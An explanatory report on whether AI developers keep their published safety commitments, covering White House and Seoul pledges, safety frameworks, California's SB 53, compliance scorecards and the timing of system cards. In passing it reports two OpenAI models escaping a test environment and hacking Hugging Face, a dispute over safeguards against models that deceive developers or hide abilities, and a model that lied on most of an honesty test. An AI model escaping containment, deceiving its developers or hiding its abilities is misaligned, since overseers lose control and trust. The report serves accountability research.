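# Which kinds of AI safety commitments developers keep and which they break

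## What have AI developers promised, and what counts as keeping a promise?

An AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public statement that it will do, or not do, something specific to reduce the risk from its systems. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, have made such commitments to the White House, at two international summits and in policies on their own websites. Most carried no penalty for breaking them, but since January 2026 a California law has turned some of them into legal duties.

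It can be hard to tell whether developers have kept their promises. Several of the promises have no deadline, some have changed since the companies made them, and in at least one prominent case a company and its critics interpret the same passage in opposite ways.

### Where the promises come from

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), signatories would:

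1. have insiders and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means attacking a model in search of dangerous behaviour;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model (whoever copies them can run the model without the developer);
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images;
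6. publish a report on each significant new model;
7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as discrimination;
8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

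The scope of the commitments changed between July and September. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. If "frontier" moves with the industry, a company behind the leaders could release a new flagship every year and never have to produce a report under the July text, but it would have to produce one each time under the September text. Under the July text, the commitments also last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text doesn't specify whose regulations, so a state law might or might not end them.

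The commitments had gaps from the start. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the marking commitment leaves out text, and that nothing in the document ties red-teaming results to the decision to release. A company could test a model, find it dangerous, report the danger and still release the model without breaking the commitments as written.

The next round came in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments and leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models, according to the chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The statement contains no deadline for the companies and no terms of access. The same day, the prime minister spoke of a "landmark agreement" to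 test new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). A company could therefore break the promise described in the speech without breaching the statement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* refers to four developers that agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. It cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

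Sixteen companies made firmer promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards it will apply. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. They could change their approach if they publicly explained why. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*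 (2024) records an update to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. MLex (2025) reported that the new signatories were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

Some companies had frameworks well before Seoul. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research group that introduced the concept, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

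Most of the frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to applying stated safeguards. In the version METR studied, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, measures for securing model weights in eleven, and conditions for halting development in eight.

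### What has become law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies most fully to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text, requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. With every new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A violation, which includes failing to follow one's own framework, carries a penalty of up to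 $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it. The provisions for checking are weak. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no particular standard for what companies disclose. Amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

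A company can also choose which of its promises the law covers. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate and much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. The detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

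The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. California said the episode did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the statute's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, asked the state to also require monitoring of models during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

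From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty to publish a framework and follow it (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two states' laws. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU AI Act commit to, among other things, defining measurable risk tiers for their models.

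SB 53 therefore gives legal force to reports and to whatever thresholds a company writes into its framework. It requires a developer to describe its approach to outside testing and to securing model weights, and then to follow that description, however modest. It does not require developers to mark AI-generated content, and it requires them only to publish their usage rules.

### Seven types of promise

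The White House text, the Seoul text and the frameworks overlap heavily, so it is easier to sort the promises by what a developer has to do.

| Type | What developers promised | When it calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Publish each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests, usually in a "model card" or "system card" | At each release in scope |
| Outside testing | Let people outside the company test models | At each release in scope, ideally beforehand |
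| Weight security | Restrict access to unreleased weights; guard against theft and insiders | All the time |
| Flaw reporting and information sharing | Reward outsiders who find flaws; share knowledge of risks with other companies and governments | When a report arrives or a finding is worth sharing |
| Content marking | Give AI-made sound and images a watermark (a hidden signal) or provenance data (signed information attached to the file), and offer a tool to recognise them | For each generating system in scope |
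| Usage rules | Enforce the developer's own rules on what customers may do | When a customer breaks a rule |
| Capability thresholds | Apply the stated safeguards, or hold the model back | When a model reaches a threshold |

Usage rules come mostly from the companies' own policies; the White House text commits developers only to reporting appropriate and inappropriate uses. The table omits its last two commitments, on societal research and on society's great challenges, because it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break a promise to prioritise or support worthy goals.

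### Seven outcomes

For each commitment the record can show one of seven outcomes.

- *Kept.* The developer did what it promised, on time. Anthropic had a framework in print well over a year before the Seoul deadline. That made the promise cheap, but it still counts as kept.
- *Kept late.* xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller framework in August 2025, six months late by Gallagher's reckoning.
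- *Partly kept.* Cohere published a framework, but METR's comparison lists it among those with no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development. The Seoul text allows thresholds of other kinds, but it does ask for a process to follow when a model crosses one.
- *Broken.* xAI's August framework barred deployment of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. An exemption of that sort should count only if it stood in the framework before the release.
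- *Withdrawn or weakened.* The developer dropped or softened the promise before it came due, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.
- *Not yet due.* The Seoul pledge to abandon a model whose risks no safeguard can contain asks nothing of a signatory that has never had such a model.
- *Unknown.* Public evidence does not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies themselves had published, and they stress that a firm may keep a promise without documenting it. Weight security is the obvious example, since a developer has good reason not to describe its defences.

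### When a developer rewrites the promise

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of two years' experience with what had and hadn't worked. In a statement quoted by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason in remarks quoted by Gallagher. He said the old rules put the company under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities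 in question, though he did not think it had made unreasonable calls.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. In Anthropic's defence, all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, the Seoul text permits them with public reasons, and Anthropic gave reasons. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees spoke of revising the policy as they learned more, and never of keeping it only if competitors adopted something similar. The commenter read the old policy as unconditional. TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment.

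The critics have a point about what people were led to expect, but a rewritten promise should have its own label rather than count as kept or broken. If it counted as kept, any developer could achieve a perfect record by deleting promises that were about to become burdensome. If it counted as broken, a company that announces a change and explains it would be treated like one that quietly ignores its own rule. The working test is which wording was in force on the day the promise called for action. A change made before that day is a withdrawal or a weakening, while a developer that changes the wording on that day or later is still judged by the old wording.

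### When both sides claim the wording

That test doesn't help when people disagree about what the old wording meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, presents it as the first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project objected that one set of safeguards was missing. It read the company's framework as also requiring protections against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities.

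According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant those protections only for models that combine high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the capacity to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that the same safeguard was questioned again in July, after the Hugging Face hack.

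The timing counts against OpenAI, which published its narrower reading when it released the model, although it could have amended the framework first. But the late clarification does not prove that the critics' reading was the intended one. A court applying SB 53 would still have to decide what the framework required, because the law exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading ones but has no such exemption from its penalty for failing to follow a framework. Until somebody with authority decides, "unknown" is the fair label, and anyone computing a compliance rate can calculate it under both readings.

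### Why a rate needs occasions

How often developers break a kind of promise depends on both the number of breaches and the number of occasions, meaning the moments when a commitment called for action and a developer could either keep it or break it. Suppose a watchdog documents three breaches of one kind of promise. The developers broke it 75% of the time if there were four occasions, but only 3% of the time if there were a hundred, assuming nobody missed a breach.

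The Seoul deadline shows how this works. Twenty companies had signed by the time of the Paris summit, and each owed one framework, which makes twenty occasions. All twelve companies on METR's list of December 2025 are signatories. The other eight are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. A report that eight companies had failed to publish would be accurate on METR's count, but a reader who never learned that twelve others had published would come away with the wrong idea. (Twelve of twenty is also not the share that published on time, as xAI's case shows.)

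Other promises are harder to count. For promises to publish reports, the number of occasions depends on the promise's scope, which differs between the July and September wordings of the White House text. Promises to secure model weights apply continuously, so they have no separate occasions to count. Thefts sometimes become public, but a year without one produces no record. Promises not yet due stay out of the denominator. Unknown outcomes need their own column, because dropping them means assuming that developers behave the same way where nobody can check. Small denominators cause statistical problems too, which are best discussed with the count itself. Public evidence is also biased toward breaches, because they make news and a system card published on time almost never does.

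## What do published scorecards show for each type of promise?

The most detailed scorecard of AI developers' promises comes from Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They compared the public record of all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments with the text the companies signed. On average, the companies scored 92% for marking AI-generated content and about 20% for securing model weights, with the other six commitments in between. These scores describe the end of 2024 and are not percentages of promises kept. Newer scorecards instead grade safety practice in general or the wording of company policies.

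### How the researchers scored sixteen companies

The White House text contains no test of whether a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own words. For example, they split the commitment on weight security into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for model weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

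A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at that date, such as OpenAI's o1. They read each company's main documents and then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for more.

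Two authors separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% substantial agreement, which is generous. About half of the final scores are ones, so two people scoring at random would agree about half the time, and the actual rate is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. The team mostly blames vague wording in the commitments and uneven documentation for the disagreements. With this much disagreement, a gap of a few points between two commitments means very little.

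The scoring was also strict in some places and lenient in others. OpenAI launched a $2 million AI literacy fund with Microsoft but got no point for helping citizens understand AI, because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations or impact. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the authors note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

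### The scores at the end of 2024

The table below shows the average score for each commitment. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's scores for individual companies, separate the seven companies that signed in July 2023 from the nine that signed later.

| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 companies | July 2023 signatories (7) | Later signatories (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content marking | 4 | 92% | 100% | 86% |
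| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 76% | 56% |
| Societal-risk research | 4 | 55% | 71% | 42% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 75% | 36% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 57% | 19% |
| Society's challenges | 3 | 35% | 43% | 30% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Weight security | 3 | 23% | 38% | 11% |

Much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the companies that signed. The July signatories earned 71% of the points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, while the other nine companies earned 6%, a single point that went to Adobe. The overall average of 34% is far from either group's score. Securing model weights, however, scored lowest of all the commitments even among the July signatories.

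The later signatories had less time, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, since the September 2023 group still had more than fifteen months. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That seems right, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell the kind of model the White House had in mind, while Salesforce and Palantir mostly sell business software. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

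Indicators that are easy to meet raise some of the averages. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to do, and all but Apple reported inappropriate uses. Without those two indicators, the average for public reporting drops from 64% to 51%. The remaining indicators cover less flattering material, such as limitations, safety tests and risks to society.

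The information-sharing score has a similar weakness. Every company got a point for joining a forum, because all sixteen belonged to a consortium convened by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), a government body that tests models. Without that point, the average score is 38%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because their agreements with the institute gave it access to their models.

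Half of the companies got the point for using outside red-teamers. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned theirs by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which is much less than letting outsiders test each new model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the commitment names.

The order of the commitments in the middle of the table depends on the evidence used. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by Heikkilä, who questioned the seven July signatories for MIT Technology Review a year after they signed. From the companies' replies, she found more evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing, flaw reporting and public reporting. In the table, which is based on published documents, the same seven companies do worse on red-teaming than on any of the last three.

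The scores leave out enforcement of usage rules and capability thresholds altogether, because the White House text commits companies to neither.

### Why the paper has two figures for weight security

The average score for weight security is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in the body of the conference version. The figures differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, is scored in two ways. In the text, Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives the sixteen companies 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%. In the appendix to the full paper, they give Palantir all three points by default because they do not believe it develops frontier models. That raises the total to 11 points, or 22.9%.

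Wang and colleagues posted the paper on 11 August 2025 and did not fix the mismatch when they revised it. The latest version, posted on 24 September 2025, still has 17% in its abstract and full marks for Palantir in its appendix.

The 23% figure fits the other numbers, since the overall average of 53.3% in the conference version is correct only if Palantir has its three points. But neither figure accurately measures promise-keeping, because a company with no frontier weights to guard has had no chance to keep or break this promise and should be excluded. Excluding Palantir gives 8 points out of 45, or 18%. One could argue for also excluding Scale AI, which largely supplies data and testing to other developers, and the figure would then be 19%. Either way, the July signatories earned all eight points, though Meta and Inflection earned none.

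### Automatic passes for content marking

The 92% for content marking has the same problem on a larger scale. Eight of the sixteen companies had flagship models that produced neither images nor sound, and Wang and colleagues automatically gave each of these companies all four marking points. Those 32 points are more than half of the 59 that companies received for this commitment.

The eight companies whose models produce images or sound averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment. Most of the shortfall came from Apple, which scored zero on all four indicators. But the average does not measure how much AI-generated content carries a mark. Microsoft, for instance, got its point for audio for watermarking speech from one feature, which imitates a user's own voice.

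Removing the automatic points for marking and for Palantir's weights lowers the overall average only from 53% to 50%. It affects the comparison between types of promise more, because nearly all of those points went to one commitment.

### What a zero and a one mean

A zero in this scorecard means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. It doesn't prove a breach, because only the commitment on public reporting obliges companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues note.

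Nvidia and Salesforce each have a zero of this kind that should be labelled "unknown". Nvidia scored zero for weight security because it describes how it helps clients secure their AI systems but does not clearly say in its documents that it applies the same practices when it trains its own models. Salesforce scored zero for flaw reporting. It considers that it has met this commitment because it runs a programme that pays outsiders for finding bugs, but it does not say whether the programme covers its AI systems.

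Silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise under public reporting, because the promise was to publish, but even there a missing item may not be a breach. Microsoft was scored on its reporting for Phi-4, a small language model, and missed a point because the published safety tests did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But the July 2023 wording Microsoft had signed did not require a report on Phi-4, which was well short of the industry frontier.

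A score of one doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. OpenAI earned a point for writing that it controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights, through an internal service, and nobody outside the company had to confirm this. The scorecard also covers only one flagship model per company. A developer that documented its flagship thoroughly and published nothing about its next three models would get the same score as one that documented all four. The scorecard therefore can't show how often companies keep their promises, because it doesn't count the occasions on which each promise applied.

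The scorecard does measure fairly well how fully companies had explained their actions by the end of 2024. The paper suggests that signatories of future commitments publish an account of what they have done, for example six months after signing. Anthropic already had a page matching each of its commitments to its actions, which the paper praises as a model without endorsing the claims on it.

### The AI Safety Index

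The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent and broader scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues' evidence, it included news reports, independent research and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors in machine learning or AI governance, then gave letter grades for whole domains. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

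| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
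| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a C+. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, and xAI fell from D to F. One passage of the report still has OpenAI's old grade. Comparisons between editions need some care because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the "current harms" domain.

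The reviewers compared companies with good practice, whether or not a company had promised it, so the index does not show that developers mostly break their promises. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute says the focus is on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments".

A company can get a poor grade without breaking a promise. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral has published a safety framework, and each received an F in that domain. Mistral had promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments, so it broke its promise. DeepSeek did not sign them and had made no such promise. A company that promises a vague framework and publishes one has kept its word but will still get a poor grade.

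The index takes some promises into account. One indicator in the information-sharing domain covers adherence to the Seoul commitments, and several reviewers marked companies down for weakening their pledges to pause. But the same domain also has indicators for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, so a company can score lower without breaking a promise.

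The Future of Life Institute's grades also don't show how companies did on each type of promise. Watermarking, bug bounties and outside testing before release all have their own indicators, but the reviewers graded only whole domains, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. A single letter grade covers a company's watermarking, benchmark results and military contracts. The institute concedes that it cannot assess how companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

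### Newer scores for the wording of promises

Nobody appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' scoring of all eight commitments with later evidence, though the Seoul Commitment Tracker website follows the pledges made at the Seoul summit. Most newer research examines the text of the safety frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each framework from 0% to 100% on how fully it addresses each of a series of criteria. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than hedged wording such as "we may consider". The scores are useful for comparing what companies have promised, but they don't measure whether companies keep those promises. A demanding framework scores well as soon as it is published, while a developer that promises little scores badly even if it does everything it promised.

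The newest measurement, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), tracks changes to the promises. Zhu collected every public version he could still find of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Of the changes he traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. This is a share of the changes, not of all commitments. The method is slightly biased towards this result because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another.

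Zhu also checked whether the developer's own announcement or changelog disclosed each material change, meaning one that alters how the commitment binds. Under a strict standard, 64% of material changes went unannounced. The figure falls to 30% under a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general area without saying what changed or in which direction. Weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings, 70% against 52%. Practice varied a lot between companies. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2 of its policy, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

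The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded the material independently. The study does not show whether developers followed the old or the new wording. It suggests comparing the documents line by line to count withdrawn or weakened promises, because developers' announcements leave out many of the changes.

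## Are safety reports published when promised?

Outsiders can check this promise more easily than most, because they can see whether a report is on the developer's website and compare its date with the model's. Developers mostly keep the promise for their main models. Of the sixteen launches from 2025 and 2026 in the table below, nine had a report within four days, usually on launch day. Three got one weeks later, and four had none of their own.

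### What the promises leave open

In the White House commitments, companies promised a report on each significant public release the commitments covered. The reports should include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, as quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). A code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023 also asks companies to report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 repeat this and add transparency about risk assessments, though signatories may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

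None of these texts sets a deadline, so a company that publishes its report a month after launch can reasonably argue that it kept to the literal wording. But the White House promise ties each report to a release, and a late report can't help people decide whether to rely on the model in the meantime. The table therefore counts days from when the public could first use a model. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the report to come out no later than the model.

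The texts also leave room for argument about which launches count. The July 2023 White House text set the frontier as its threshold, so a company can say that a new model falls below it. None of the texts specifies whether a "preview" or "experimental" version is a release.

### Sixteen launches

| Developer and model | Release date | Report date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | About three weeks later | 22 |
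| xAI Grok 3 | February 2025 | None found by July 2025 | – |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April (short), 28 April (fuller) | 22, 34 |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | By 9 April | 4 at most |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April | 1 at most |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August (date on the card) | 42 |
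| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | With the model | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | – |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | With the model | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | June 2026 (preview), July 2026 (general) | With the preview; new version 9 July | 0 |
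| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September | 0 |

An August 2025 TIME article reports the delays for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and says that GPT-5 had a same-day report. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) covers the other April 2025 launches. Fortune (2026) describes the GPT-5.3-Codex report as released with the model, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has the same date as the launch. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to give test details in a system card at launch, and the safety overview it published with the model links to the full card.

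The table includes a disproportionate number of launches that drew complaints, and Anthropic appears only once, so the true share of late or missing reports is probably lower than seven in sixteen.

All three late reports were for models released between February and July 2025. Of the eight launches since then, six had a report on launch day, and two, both stronger versions of a model that already had a card, had no report of their own. Eight launches are too few to prove a trend, but they suggest that the argument has moved from when a report is due to which models need one.

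### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because it was an "experimental" release, a limited rollout to collect feedback before the production launch, and that a model card would come with the production version. But according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier.

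Google published the first model card 22 days after the launch. The card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and had only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

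On 28 April, 34 days after launch, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not to a dangerous level. It also planned to publish a longer technical report "once per model family", after general availability. It appears to have published that report in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

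In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to commit to a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers for each release. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks.

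Google's "experimental" defence is weak because a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is public in any ordinary sense. It may be reasonable to try a model on a few thousand volunteers before writing everything up, but a company can publish a report even during a real preview. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It published a detailed system card with that preview, so outsiders could read about the model's risks before most of them could use it.

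Google's better argument is that nobody had set a date. If the commitment requires only that a report eventually exist, Google kept it. "Kept late" still seems the fairest label, because the promise concerned public releases and a launch-day report was plainly feasible. OpenAI published one for o3 within a day of its release that same month, and Google says it had already done the testing.

### Deep Research and Grok 4

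OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, in February 2025. It said it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch, but it took 22 days to publish the safety report. The delay was as long as Google's but drew less attention. OpenAI's next reports came out much faster, so this looks more like a slip than a policy.

xAI's record is worse. The company did not sign the White House commitments, but it did sign the Seoul ones, which include public reporting. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for a model card for Grok 3 and found none, and xAI's announcement of the model gave no safety results either. The next model, Grok 4, came out that month. On 29 August TIME reported that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for it, and the article carries no reply from the company. The Grok 4 card on xAI's website bears the date 20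 August, so either TIME overlooked it or xAI posted it later than that date. In both cases users had the model for at least six weeks before they had the report.

### Models that never got a card

OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 and said it would not, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan object that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety tests had shown some risk, though below the level that would have blocked its release. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

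That is a good argument for publishing a report, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had promised one. GPT-4.1 was less capable than OpenAI's best models, so neither version of the White House text covered it. "Not yet due" fits this case better than "broken".

This argument is harder to make for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that only Thinking has a system card. The post describes Pro as probably the best model in the world at many tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research and running cyberattacks. An edit adds that OpenAI's Pro models have lacked system cards since at least o3-pro.

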